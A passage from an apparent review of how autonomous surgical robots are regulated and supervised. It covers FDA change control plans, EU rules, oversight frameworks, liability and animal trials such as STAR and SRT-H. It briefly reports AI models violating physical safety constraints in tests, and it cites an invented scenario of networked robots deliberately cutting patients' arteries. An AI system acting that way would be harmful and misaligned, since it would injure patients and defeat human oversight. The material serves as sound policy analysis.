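For both, Moon Surgical has to repeat the tests it used for the original instrument types and meet equivalent performance requirements. The original test used an independent set of videos that included instrument brands absent from the model's training data. The company measured average precision, which reflects how many of the model's detections are correct, and average recall, which reflects how many of the instruments present it detects. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for each measure had to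 meet the specification, which is stricter than requiring only the best estimate to meet it. The public summary gives neither the pass marks nor the number of videos, so outsiders cannot tell how demanding the test is.

This is a modest use of a PCCP. Neither change lets the software steer a cutting instrument or choose a surgical step. If the retrained model fails to track a hook, the camera will probably be badly aimed, and the surgeon can reposition it by hand. The plan does not list changes to the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and torque, or to the brakes that engage after a fault.

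The June clearance also shows how the ordinary route works for the same machine. Moon Surgical used the March version as the predicate for a Maestro that could send its logs over Wi-Fi or 5G, ran a newer operating system and weighed 32 kilograms less. The company ran software and bench tests but did not repeat the usability and cadaver tests from March. It reasoned that the changes did not affect the user interface or add risks.

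Maestro is the only surgical robot confirmed to have a PCCP, though a full search of FDA records could find others. Hospitals can check individual devices in these records. For example, the 2026 record for a needle driver made by Parallel Robotics lists "No" in the field for whether the FDA authorised a PCCP.

### An example: retraining a robot that places clips

A harder case is an imaginary robot that places clips during gallbladder removal. Its vision model finds the cystic duct, the tube that drains the gallbladder, and proposes where the clips should go. The robot places each clip only after the surgeon approves its position. The robot's predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lists two changes: retraining the model on more video of the same operation and adding recognition of two more brands of clip applier.

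| Proposed change | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on more gallbladder operations, filmed with the same type of camera, to locate the duct more accurately | Inside the plan | The plan lists it, and the input and use stay the same |
| Recognise a clip applier from one of the two listed brands | Inside the plan | The plan lists it |
| Carry out the listed retraining, but have one surgeon label the test images when the protocol requires three | Probably a new submission | The company did not follow the protocol |
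| Add images from a fluorescence camera, which shows a dye in the bile ducts | New submission | The plan does not cover this kind of input |
| Place clips without the surgeon's approval | New submission, possibly by a more demanding route | The robot takes over a decision, which adds risks the FDA has not reviewed |
| Clip blood vessels during kidney surgery | New submission | The robot has a new use |

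These answers follow the pattern of hypothetical cases in the FDA's 2024 guidance. In one, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. In another, a company wants its skin-lesion software to accept thermal images, which also requires a new submission because the plan covers only ordinary cameras.

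Retraining can also have unplanned benefits. The guidance describes a patient monitor that, after retraining to detect deterioration, can also predict it. The manufacturer cannot add that claim under its plan, because the protocol contains no test for prediction. If the clip robot's new model happened to recognise bleeding, its manufacturer could not add that claim under its plan either.

A good release test for the clip robot would start with video the company had not used to train or tune the model. The FDA recommends independent test data, generally from different sites than the training data. Several surgeons would mark the duct and the safe places for a clip without seeing the model's output. The company would then compare the new model with the version the FDA originally authorised, using the pass marks set in the plan.

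The test should count wrong-structure errors separately from overall accuracy, because a model might find the cystic duct in 99% of images and mistake the common bile duct for it in the rest. A clip across the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the intestine, can cause serious injury. The test should also check whether the robot stops when it cannot see the cystic duct, and report results separately for inflamed and bleeding tissue, where the anatomy is harder to recognise. The complete robot should then place clips in ex vivo tissue, because it could still misplace a clip even if the model labels the duct correctly on video.

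If a company compares each release with the previous one and allows a loss of one percentage point in accuracy, five releases could lose five points in total even though each one passed. Comparing each release with the original version keeps the total permitted loss at one point. The FDA's patient monitor example uses the original device as the comparison in this kind of test, and a plan for a robot that cuts or clips tissue should do the same.

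Before an update goes live, the hospital should learn the new version number, what changed, how the new model performed (including on difficult cases), and whether staff need training. It should also know how to return to the previous version and record the version used in each operation, so that it can later link a cluster of injuries to an update. The FDA recommends that labelling disclose that a device has a predetermined change control plan and, as appropriate, describe the changes made, current performance, the data used and how users will hear about updates. These are mostly recommendations, although the law lets the agency require labelling that users need for safe use.

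### Two tests in the European Union

In the EU, the same update may have to be assessed under both medical device law and the AI Act. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer needs the notified body's approval before changing an individually certified device, such as a class III device, if the change could affect the device's safety, performance or conditions of use. Manufacturers of class IIa robots and most class IIb robots must instead inform the notified body of planned substantial changes to their quality system or range of devices.

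"Significant change" has a narrower meaning in the regulation. Some devices certified under the older EU directives may stay on sale during a transition period, provided their design and intended purpose do not change significantly. EU guidance treats replacing an input that the user previously had to give with a closed-loop algorithm as a significant change. A manufacturer that removed the surgeon's approval step from an older clip robot would therefore probably lose the right to keep selling it under the transition rules.

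The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

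This exemption resembles a PCCP, but it applies only to the AI Act. The Medical Device Regulation has no general equivalent, so the notified body might still have to approve planned retraining that does not count as a substantial modification under the AI Act. The AI Act also makes a hospital the legal provider of a high-risk system if the hospital substantially modifies it. A hospital that retrained a robot on data from its own patients could therefore take on the manufacturer's duties once the high-risk rules apply to medical devices.

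### Is it safe to authorise changes in advance?

Companies usually argue that change control plans speed up updates. Moon Surgical (2025) presented its plan as a way to develop ScoPilot further, and according to the trade site Surgical Robotics Technology, the plan lets the company build, test and deploy new versions "more efficiently". Neither source includes a figure for the time saved. For the June clearance, the FDA received the application on 31 March 2025 and cleared it 88 days later, so a plan could save a wait of roughly that length for each covered update. The company must still collect data, retrain and test, which may take longer than the review.

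Patients benefit from the time saved only if the update is better. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) helps because the company must commit to a test before it knows the result, and cannot switch to an easier measure if a new model performs worse than expected. The safeguard would be weaker if the FDA accepted low pass marks, and the Maestro summary shows that the public may have no way to find out whether it did.

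The fixed test also has a drawback, because a protocol written in 2025 may not cover a hazard that surgeons discover in 2027. The company generally needs a new submission to change the protocol.

The main objection to predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) is that many individually acceptable changes can add up to a device the FDA would not have authorised. The rules partly address this. When a company uses a device with a PCCP as the predicate for a new 510(k), it must compare the new device with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes under the plan, so a series of unreviewed updates cannot become the baseline for the next product. But once the FDA clears an updated version in a later submission, that version can serve as a predicate, and the agency does not intend to re-examine whether changes made under the plan were adequate.

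If engineers test successive versions of a model on the same videos and keep the versions that score well, they gradually fit the model to those videos. The company needs to keep its test data away from the developers and add new cases over time.

Hospitals may also not know which version their robots are running. To address this, Moon Surgical plans to have an employee install each update and to send users a release note and a new manual. Remote updates would make a change easier to miss, especially for a surgeon who works at several hospitals. The FDA's public record shows whether a plan exists but not which version a particular robot has.

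A PCCP seems reasonable for a camera that a surgeon can easily correct. For a robot that places clips, it seems reasonable only for narrow retraining, and only if the new version is compared with the original and the whole machine is physically tested. This judgement is based on the design of the rules, because no published study appears to have compared patient outcomes under a PCCP with those under ordinary review.

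### Drift after authorisation

A PCCP governs changes that a manufacturer decides to make. It does less to detect a worn joint or a gradual shift in the patients a hospital treats. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose monitoring for such drift by continuously measuring how far a robot has moved from its certified baseline. They work at Wybe Labs, which sells governance tools for autonomous systems and stands to gain if regulators or hospitals adopt the idea.

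Their baseline is a region, B, containing all the states in which the robot counts as certified. If S(t) is the robot's observed state at time t, its distance from the baseline is:

Δ(t) = d(S(t), B)

The distance is zero while the robot is inside the region. Outside it, the distance is measured to the nearest point in the region. A robot complies while the distance is zero or within an agreed tolerance. Eide and Holt acknowledge that in practice nobody can compute this distance as a single number. A monitoring team would instead have to track several indirect measures of the software, the robot's cognitive abilities, its performance of the task and its surroundings.

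The proposed response depends on what has drifted. If the clip robot's placement errors grew because of a worn joint, the hospital would narrow what the robot may do, reassess it and, if necessary, suspend it. If the robot had not changed but the hospital had begun to treat many more patients with severe inflammation, the original tests would no longer represent the robot's work. In that case, Eide and Holt propose recertifying the robot for the new conditions or revising its operating envelope, without automatically reducing its authority.

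That distinction is useful for finding a remedy, but less useful for protecting the next patient. A rise in misplaced clips is equally dangerous whatever the cause, and the hospital may not know the cause for weeks. Restricting the robot first would be safer in both cases. *ARC-2* provides for an immediate response when a robot suddenly leaves its permitted conditions, but for a review when its surroundings drift gradually.

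Other parts of the proposal are more cautious. A robot's certified ability would depend on its worst confirmed performance, not its average. A single bad reading would not count until someone confirmed that it was not a sensor fault. Monitoring could automatically reduce a robot's authority, but only people could expand it. If its authority were withdrawn, the robot would usually bring its current action to a safe point before stopping.

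None of this has been tested. Eide and Holt have no operational data for setting thresholds, and they report no false-alarm rates or simulations. Such data would be hard to collect in surgery. A robot can log its state every second, but a hospital may perform only a few hundred of a given operation in a year, and serious errors should be rare.

The earlier proposal on which this builds (Eide and Holt, 2026, in *ARC*) limits a robot's autonomy according to how it learns. It uses its own scale from A0 (teleoperated) to A5 (open autonomy). A robot whose software is frozen, or changes only through tested releases, could reach A4. One that learns on site could reach A3, and one that learns from a whole fleet only A2, unless each site controls its updates. The reasoning is that a robot learning on site may be materially different a month after its assessment. Permission would also cover only one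 robot, one type of task and one site, so a move to another hospital would require a new decision. FDA authorisation, by contrast, covers a device wherever it is used as labelled.

A robot would need at least 400 supervised hours, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, to earn A3 for a task such as delivering meals in a care home. That allows one intervention in 400 hours, which is too few to tell whether a robot met the limit through reliability or by chance. Eide and Holt describe these thresholds as proposals that nobody has validated empirically.

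The limits on learning would hardly matter for surgery, because *ARC* separately caps all clinical actions on the body at A1, assisted execution under continuous supervision. A robot that mills bone by itself while the surgeon watches would exceed this cap even if its software never changed, because supervised task autonomy is A2. The proposal as written would therefore prohibit a kind of robot that the FDA has already cleared.

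## Proposals for limiting a robot's actions and keeping humans in authority

ARC's cap on clinical actions applies equally to a robot that mills bone and one that sews bowel. Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, argue instead that supervision should depend on the tissue as well as the robot's level of autonomy. Bone keeps its shape, so a robot can measure it precisely and predict how the surgical scene will change. Bowel moves with breathing and blood flow, so a surgeon supervising a robot that sews it has to check more often and make harder judgements.

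### How much control is meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2013 the NGO Article 36 pointed out that a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on, with no other information, does not meaningfully control the weapon. Ficuciello and colleagues apply the same test to surgery, where a surgeon's approval counts only if the surgeon has enough time and information to judge what the robot is about to do, and can still change it.

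Their argument assumes that robots cannot bear moral responsibility. The duty to prevent harm therefore falls on people, who can fulfil it only if they have real control over the machine. This means that some human must be in charge, but not necessarily the surgeon in the room. Engineers, for example, exercise a kind of control over a pacemaker when they design and test it. The case for the surgeon also assumes that a person watching the operation can notice an error and correct it in time, which only experiments can establish.

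Ficuciello and colleagues set out what control requires at each autonomy level from 0 to 3, but leave out levels 4 and 5 because they consider them too speculative.

| Level | What the surgeon must be able to do | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Check that the scaled and steadied movements match what the surgeon intended | Very little, since the surgeon directs every movement |
| 1 | Override a robot that resists or redirects the surgeon's hand | Forbidden regions that the software has worked out for itself |
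| 2 | Watch a task without touching the instruments, and step in promptly | Soft tissue, and a robot that adapts as the tissue moves |
| 3 | Understand a proposed strategy, compare it with the alternatives and decide in time | Strategies that the software has learned from data and cannot explain |

At level 2, the surgeon's job depends partly on the tissue. ROBODOC mills a cavity in the thigh bone for a hip implant, while STAR, a research robot, has sewn bowel in an anaesthetised pig. Unlike ROBODOC's surgeon, STAR's surgeon must also judge whether the robot is adapting correctly each time the bowel shifts.

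The group does not say how closely a surgeon has to watch. One way to make the idea testable would be to compare the time available with the time needed:

t(harm) > t(notice) + t(decide) + t(stop)

Here t(harm) is the time from the first visible sign of an error to the injury. The surgeon needs t(notice) to see the sign and t(decide) to decide how to respond, and the robot needs t(stop) to halt. If a needle moves at 5 millimetres a second towards a blood vessel 2 millimetres away, t(harm) is 0.4 seconds, and a stop button offers almost no protection. The manufacturer would have to slow the needle near vessels or let the software stop it. Soft tissue often shortens the time available, but a loose clamp on a bone does too, so tissue type is only a rough guide to how much supervision a robot needs.

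Ficuciello and colleagues also identify a difficulty for their own position. Few surgeons can sew very small vessels by hand, so one attraction of automating microsurgery is that less expert surgeons could offer the operation. But if only an expert can tell when the robot is going wrong, the robot does not reduce the need for experts. Recognising a bad stitch may take less skill than placing a good one, in which case special training for supervisors would help. The group raises the question of training but cites no evidence that it works.

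One proposal would remove the need for a surgeon's approval in some emergencies. When an aneurysm bleeds, for example, a robot might plan and carry out the first stabilising step faster than a surgeon could review the plan. The proposal adds a new level of autonomy between 3 and 4, "restricted unconditional autonomy", in which the robot completes a narrow subtask without permission. In a milder version, the robot would start by default while the surgeon has a few moments to veto.

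This exception follows from their reasoning, because they value human control partly for the patient's sake, and here waiting for approval could harm the patient. However, it would require good evidence that the robot is both faster and accurate enough in these emergencies, which are the hardest to study. No robot had such permission when they wrote.

### Three ways to specify a robot's limits

*The robotic PIANO* proposes a separate declaration list for each automated function, with items ranging from its operating domain to its accountable supervisor. This is the most direct way to write down the limits on a robot's actions.

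An example in the review shows why one declaration for a whole operation would not be enough. During steady suturing with a hand-driven robot, one surgeon can control the camera, two needle drivers and a third arm, while the bedside assistant handles suction and keeps emergency access to the patient. If heavy bleeding hides the tissue, this arrangement may delay the rescue, so some of the surgeon's functions should pass to the bedside team at once. An autonomous suturing function would also need separate handover plans for a quiet phase and for a bleed.

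The reviewers think control should move from the surgeon to an automated function if the function performs better within its declared domain and hands over safely. They acknowledge that nobody has validated their framework or checked whether two people would apply it to the same operation in the same way.

*Toward Autonomous Clinics* proposes reporting autonomy on four dimensions:

- what the robot can sense, plan or carry out
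- what its AI can recommend, prioritise or explain
- how far the work can proceed without continuous human input
- who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can override the system and remains accountable.

This would have prevented much of the confusion over how to grade bone mills and eye lasers. The review then undoes some of the benefit by sorting systems into four overall levels: low, assistant, task-based and high autonomy. The level rises with a system's capability and falls with human involvement. A sophisticated robot under close supervision and a crude one that staff leave alone could get the same label, so hospitals would learn more from the four separate answers.

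For task-based autonomy, the review proposes a defined task boundary and an automatic stop or call for help when the system's confidence is low. It recommends measuring task success, how often humans intervene and safety stops occur, and errors in force and path. It rejects using the same numerical cut-offs for all clinical robots, because a force or delay that is acceptable in ultrasound scanning may be unacceptable in surgery. This is sensible, but a hospital has no pass mark until somebody sets one for the particular task.

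ARC, proposed by Eide and Holt, goes further and sets up a system of permissions. Its main premise is that a robot's ability to do a task does not settle whether it should be allowed to do it in a given place. ARC would require a safety test of the underlying AI model, a certificate for the whole robot, and authorisation for the particular task and site. The model test comes from Google DeepMind. The certification and authorisation schemes are products of Wybe Labs, which employs Eide and Holt, so their claim that all three are necessary deserves some caution.

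The authorisation depends partly on how closely the robot works with people. Work with no contact is class C0, and work near people or in conversation with them is C1. Physical assistance is C2, which ARC limits to supervised task autonomy with a person watching live. Clinical actions on the body are C3, which ARC limits to assisted execution.

A robot that encounters a problem must secure anything it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person, and then wait for a human. A near miss or minor injury automatically suspends the robot's authorisation, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it.

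In *The Bot is Up!*, Jones and Bramstedt (2026) propose the HOT-Bot framework, under which developers would make surgical robots humane, keep them under human oversight and be transparent about their use of AI. They say the surgeon must always be able to override the robot and remains ultimately accountable. The robot should also alert the surgeon when it is uncertain, for instance if it finds an unexpected tumour beside the one it is removing. Bramstedt is an employee and shareholder of the drug company Roche, and Jones is a paid member of its ethics advisory group.

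Their argument for keeping a surgeon in the loop rests on two invented examples. In one, a robot misses a tumour while no surgeon is watching, although a surgeon might have missed it too. In the other, networked robots deliberately cut a major artery in patients around the world. A surgeon with a stop button would probably react too late to save the artery, so this example better supports restricting the robots' network connections and movements than requiring human oversight.

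### A robot that closes a bowel join

An example makes the differences between the three specifications clearer. Suppose a surgeon has removed a diseased piece of bowel and wants a robot to sew the two ends together. The robot scans the edges and proposes where each stitch should go. The surgeon approves the plan, then watches with one foot on a stop pedal while the robot sews. If the bowel moves, the robot adjusts the remaining stitches within limits the manufacturer has fixed.

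A declaration like the one *The robotic PIANO* recommends might restrict the function to healthy bowel within a certain range of diameters, with both edges visible and no heavy bleeding. The failure modes it lists would include a broken thread, a missed edge and a stitch that catches the opposite wall and narrows the passage. Either the surgeon or the bedside assistant could stop the robot. The handover plan would explain how the surgeon takes over if the needle is halfway through the tissue.

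| Version of the case | *The robotic PIANO* | *Toward Autonomous Clinics* | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot sews while the surgeon watches | Possible after a full declaration | Possible as task-based autonomy, with a stop or call for help at low confidence | Forbidden |
| The surgeon guides the needle and the robot steadies it | Possible after a simpler declaration | Possible as low autonomy | Possible with authorisation for that robot, task and site |
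| The hospital sends the robot to another site | The declaration stands if the required conditions are the same | No new permission, but the answers on workflow and authority may change | A new authorisation |

Only ARC is an authorisation scheme, so "possible" in the other columns means that the proposal does not rule the robot out. A regulator or hospital would still have to decide whether the evidence was good enough.

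ARC forbids the supervised robot because Eide and Holt hold that clinical actions must remain the actions of healthcare staff, with the robot at most their instrument. ARC would still forbid it even if trials showed that the robot's joins leaked half as often as a surgeon's. Under *The robotic PIANO*, the same trials would be a reason to let the robot do the stitching. The proposals therefore disagree most deeply about whether evidence can ever justify letting a robot perform a clinical act. Jones and Bramstedt fall in between, since they rule out full autonomy only "for now", without saying what would change their minds.

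ARC's other rules also fit this case poorly. Withdrawing to a safe position makes sense for a robot carrying meals, but a surgical arm that withdrew with its needle through the bowel could tear the tissue. Another rule revokes a robot's permission after one injury requiring treatment. Surgeons' joins sometimes leak too, so this rule could remove a robot whose joins leak less often than theirs. Comparing the two leak rates would be fairer.

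Participants at a US workshop in December 2025 were more favourable to a robot of this kind, with reservations. Wachs (2026) reports in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine* that the participants, who included surgeons, engineers, companies and federal funding agencies, saw shared control as the most realistic near-term model. They expected robots to take over camera control, bone cutting, needle placement and suturing along predefined paths fairly soon. They expected soft-tissue dissection, control of bleeding and complex joins to take much longer.

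The bowel robot has features of both groups because it follows a planned path through moving tissue. The forecast is informed opinion from discussions of about 30 minutes at a meeting whose hosts wanted to launch a research centre in the field.

All the proposals call for people to define the robot's task in advance, to be able to take back control, and to remain answerable for the result. Few set numerical thresholds. Besides the 400 supervised hours and the limit on interventions, ARC requires a robot to follow its fallback steps correctly in at least 98% of exceptions. With fewer than 50 exceptions on record, a single failure puts the robot below 98%, so in a short trial it must follow the steps correctly every time. None of these three figures has been validated, and the certification scores in Eide and Holt's example of a care-home robot are invented.

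The source cited for the cap on clinical actions is a study of how older people perceive social robots, which is weak support for a rule about surgery. The best-supported figure in ARC comes from tests by Google DeepMind researchers, in which GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each violated at least 30% of the physical safety constraints for a given robot body. Newer models have overtaken these 2025 models, and none of the three was operating a surgical robot. The result is a good reason to test the AI model inside a robot, but it does not show how much autonomy the bowel robot should have.

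### Who should set the rules

*Who Should Govern Surgical AI?* (Singer, 2026) summarises and disputes a 2026 commentary in *JAMA Surgery* which holds that surgeons should lead. The commentators argue that "human oversight" needs a precise meaning when a team has seconds to act, and that the people who do the work know best what is feasible. They find the FDA's guidance and the EU's AI Act too abstract about oversight. They warn that if surgeons stay away, engineers, administrators and regulators will write the rules, and surgeons may end up liable for machines they could not control.

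Surgeons seem to be poorly represented in governance. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) quotes a *JAMA* article that calls their part in it "scattered". Many surgical societies have no permanent contact with regulators, while technology companies and hospital managers are always present.

The complaint that the rules are abstract is partly right, since the AI Act sets no time limit for stopping a robot, and surgeons could help to propose one for each procedure. Their expertise justifies a large role in drafting the rules, but it is a weaker argument for letting them lead, because surgeons are not usually experts in testing software and have their own interests to protect. For example, the commentators list the loss of surgeons' professional autonomy as a harm, though it does not necessarily harm patients.

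Singer, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, wants no gatekeeper. In Singer's view, central control slows innovation, protects established firms and gives a false sense of safety, and putting surgeons in charge would only replace one group of insiders with another. Under Singer's proposal, manufacturers would be liable for defects in the systems they design, train and update, and clinicians for the decisions they control. Companies would have to disclose what their robots can do and how they fail. Patients would then choose, with help from independent evaluators who could publish ratings but not block a product.

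The principle that liability should follow control is the best part of this proposal. Ficuciello and colleagues similarly argue on ethical grounds that a surgeon is to blame for a robot's error only if the surgeon neglected to supervise the robot properly and could have prevented the harm. HOT-Bot's rule that the surgeon is always accountable looks unfair by comparison, at least for errors nobody could have caught in time.

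Singer's evidence against gatekeeping is less convincing. Singer cites laws that let existing hospitals block new competitors and laws that restrict what nurse practitioners may do. These laws show that professional and commercial interests can capture regulation, but not that testing devices before sale does more harm than good.

There is some evidence that approval is expensive. Yang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which bringing a device to market cost an average of about $31 million by the 510(k) route and $94 million by full approval. The 510(k) route took an average of 10 months from the first filing, and full approval took 54 months from the first contact with the FDA. The different starting points exaggerate the gap. The survey did not measure how many injuries the extra testing prevented.

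Disclosure is also limited because patients can compare only the risks that somebody has measured. Suppose a robot seriously injures one patient in 1,000 and surgeons injure one in 2,000. A study would need about 47,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A trial before sale would not detect it either. Even when ratings exist, a patient with a bleeding aneurysm cannot stop to compare them. But a regulator can require a limit on force or a reliable stop before the first patient is at risk, whereas a court acts only after an injury.

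Singer's system would also require someone to work out who controlled what. In *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022) argue that this becomes harder as robots gain autonomy, because the surgeon, the support staff, the hospital and the manufacturer each handle part of the operation. An injury may result from how their actions interact, even if none of them was clearly careless.

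They propose "Robo-Terms", standard terms that would divide responsibilities before the operation, modelled on the Incoterms that buyers and sellers use in international trade. For the bowel robot, the terms could make the manufacturer responsible for the accuracy of the stitching software, the hospital for maintenance and the surgeon for approving the plan. Such terms would help the parties settle disputes with each other, but an agreement between a hospital and a manufacturer could not by itself take away a patient's right to sue.

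Jacobs would rely on standards from professional and accrediting bodies. As a precedent, Jacobs cites the American College of Surgeons and the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, because they set objective criteria for surgical care. Jacobs also points to aviation, which became very safe through standardisation, training, certification and international coordination. In Jacobs's view, patients should know who or what is performing the operation and who is accountable if it goes wrong.

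Accreditation can cover matters that the FDA largely does not regulate, such as whether a hospital trains its supervisors and rehearses taking over from the robot. But Jacobs gives no figures for the safety gains from earlier surgical standards. The comparison with aviation also supports government regulation at least as strongly as it supports professional standards, because public authorities certify aircraft and license pilots.

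These bodies could share the work. For the bowel robot, the FDA could require proof that it stops reliably, surgeons could define a safe handover, accreditors could check that hospitals practise it, and whoever controls the robot could be liable for harm. This arrangement would be slower than Singer wants, but the robot would be tested for basic faults before it treated its first patients.

### Does an autonomous robot practise medicine?

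Some writers doubt that the FDA could regulate a fully autonomous robot. The Regulatory Review's *Robotic Surgeries Need Regulatory Attention* (2020) sets out the argument that the FDA has no authority over the practice of medicine, so it cannot regulate a robot that operates by itself if that counts as practising medicine.

The conclusion does not follow, because a machine can be a medical device and practise medicine at the same time. Yang and colleagues noted this of robots at level 5 and "possibly Level 4". The FDA could still decide whether the robot's arms, sensors and software were safe enough to sell. It already regulates implanted defibrillators as devices, although they act without a clinician.

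The argument does expose a gap in who supervises medical judgement. When a doctor uses a robot outside its authorised uses, the doctor's licence, the hospital and the courts provide some check. If the robot chose the operation, no licensed person would have made the decision. The FDA could confine the robot to its authorised uses, but it would be regulating choices it now leaves to doctors.

Yang and colleagues suggested that the medical profession license the robot, which would fill this gap in principle but would be difficult to carry out. Examiners license a human surgeon after years of training and a limited set of tests, assuming that someone who handles the tested cases well will handle others sensibly. Software may pass the same tests and then fail on a case that a junior doctor would find easy.

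If level 4 or 5 surgical robots reach clinical use, a licence would also have to specify which software version it covers and whether the robot must be examined again after an update.

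## Laboratory and animal experiments

Robots have sewn bowel, clipped the gallbladder's duct and removed an appendix with little human guidance, but only in animals or in organs taken from animals. Most of these robots are research prototypes that handle soft tissue, unlike the bone-milling robots already in hospitals. Shahid and colleagues systematically reviewed 220 studies of surgical robots that learn by trial and error or by imitating people. They found no report of a robot trained by trial and error operating by itself inside a living person.

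### Bowel joins in pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) works much like the bowel robot imagined in the previous section. Its 2016 version stitched bowel in live pigs under supervision. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a review from January 2026, reports that robots in early experiments of this kind matched or surpassed expert surgeons in precision and consistency. Evenly spaced stitches should help prevent leaks, since bowel contents can escape through a wide gap, but even spacing does not prove that fewer patients would have a leak.

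In 2022 an updated STAR operated on four live pigs through small incisions, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*. *At the cutting edge* (Khanna, Raison and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. One arm holds a suturing tool and the other a pair of cameras. A neural network uses the camera images and near-infrared markers on the tissue to find where the stitches should go and track how far the bowel has moved. The surgeon chooses from the software's proposed suture plans and can modify them. The robot then sews in time with the animal's breathing, while a force sensor helps it keep the right tension on the thread.

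Khanna and colleagues describe the results as comparable to manual keyhole surgery. Results from four pigs cannot support a much stronger claim, because a robot whose joins leaked in 30% of operations would still complete four operations without a leak about one time in four. STAR also needed specially marked tissue, a highly controlled setting and a plan fixed beforehand.

### How SRT-H clips and cuts

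A team from Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical built a robot that needs neither markers nor a fixed plan. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on the part of gallbladder removal in which the surgeon clips and cuts the duct and the artery. The robot completed this part without human intervention on all eight gallbladders in the test, which had been removed from pigs (ex vivo) and had not appeared in its training data. It did not free the gallbladder from the liver.

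SRT-H runs on a da Vinci robot and divides the work between two neural networks. Every three seconds, the high-level network takes the five most recent images from the endoscope, the camera that films the operation, and puts the next step into words, for example "place second clip on left tube". It also outputs a flag that signals whether something has gone wrong and, if so, a corrective instruction such as "move the right gripper away from me". The low-level network receives the correction if the flag is on and the ordinary step if it is off. It combines this instruction with images from the endoscope and from cameras on the robot's wrists to generate about two seconds of arm movement.

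Both networks learned by imitation from more than 18,000 short demonstrations, which people recorded on 34 pig gallbladders while driving the robot by hand. The team has released the demonstrations as a dataset called *ImitateCholec*. In some of them, according to the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), the developers deliberately put the robot into a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then showed it how to recover and finish the task.

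*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the high-level network predicted the right next step 97% of the time and set the correction flag correctly 95% of the time. It selected the right correction, out of 18 kinds, only 70% of the time. A wrong selection does not necessarily spoil the operation, because the network issues a new instruction three seconds later.

ZME Science reported that the robot corrected itself about six times per procedure. In one of the team's recordings, the robot moves the clip applier toward both tubes at once, and a corrective instruction then directs it to just one. This kind of correction is possible only until the jaws close, because a misplaced clip may be hard to remove and a cut cannot be undone. A robot that relies on correcting its own errors therefore needs separate evidence that it catches them before they become irreversible,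 and three seconds between checks is a long time for that.

In these trials, the robot paused while people loaded clips and changed tools, as a nurse normally would. In a preliminary comparison with one expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments less and with smoother motions but took nearly 41% longer. The team altered the instruments for this comparison so that they made the motions without clipping or cutting, which let the surgeon and the robot work on the same tissue. The comparison was a fair test of movement, but it did not test whose clips would have held better.

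### Live rabbits and other results from 2026

The strongest result of 2026 comes from Seoul, where a robot that had learned from surgeons' movements removed the appendix from live rabbits. Most keyhole surgery is still done with hand-held instruments, whose movements nobody records. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) therefore clipped a small sensor unit to the shaft of ordinary instruments, recorded 849 usable demonstrations on four rabbits, and used them to train a policy, the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movements.

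They then ran the policy on four other rabbits in a single day. A surgeon placed the instruments, handed over control and could take it back at any moment. In three animals the robot grasped and lifted the appendix, brought up the second instrument and cut through the tissue with electric current, without the surgeon touching the instruments. This took 15 to 34 seconds. The researchers believe this was the first time a learned policy had activated an electrosurgical tool in a live animal. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started in an awkward position, the controller halted it before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of follow-up with no visible abnormality.

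The policy needs the current phase of the operation as an input, and the surgeon, as well as watching, supplied it by pressing a key. Software meant to identify the phase from the video matched the surgeon's input on only 24.6% of control steps, because the endoscope in the live operations produced images unlike the training images. A different camera was enough to make this component fail, which is a small-scale example of the hospital-to-hospital problem described in the change control section.

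Yee and colleagues also bounded the robot's actions in several ways. The current could flow only if the policy's request passed a threshold twice in a row, the cutting jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator's interlock allowed it. The arms would stop if an instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres from the point where it entered the body, since a shaft that pushes sideways there can injure the abdominal wall. This deviation never exceeded 0.84 millimetres under the policy, and every reading above 5 millimetres that day occurred while a person was driving the arms. However, the study had no surgeon's result to compare with the robot's, and Yee and several colleagues are affiliated with Rosota, a company in Seoul.

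Robots that mill bone have already been cleared for use, but research on robots that adapt a cut as it proceeds is at an earlier stage. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ArthroCut*, trained a language-and-vision model on recordings of 21 knee replacements. The model writes short commands to move, align and cut, and a filter blocks commands that break set rules, such as a cut before the saw is properly aligned. In seven bench trials on an artificial knee, the system achieved an average success rate of 86% over the six standard cuts. That rate would be poor for a robot in a hospital, but bench trials are the right place to find such shortcomings.

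*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* has a better comparator than most of these experiments. In a simulated gallbladder operation, the same surgeon worked with the autonomous assistant and with human assistants at three levels of experience, the best of whom was a long-standing partner. Using the same surgeon throughout makes it easier to attribute a difference to the assistant, but it also makes the result depend on that surgeon's habits.

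The autonomous stroke robots in ARPA-H's August 2026 funding programme are further from clinical use. Yang and colleagues consider robotic clot removal less developed than robotic treatment of the heart's arteries, with magnetic steering through the brain's vessels still in preclinical testing.

### How little eight successes prove

A perfect record in a short series is compatible with a high failure rate. Suppose the robot's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably plausible, known as the 95% upper bound:

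p(upper) = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

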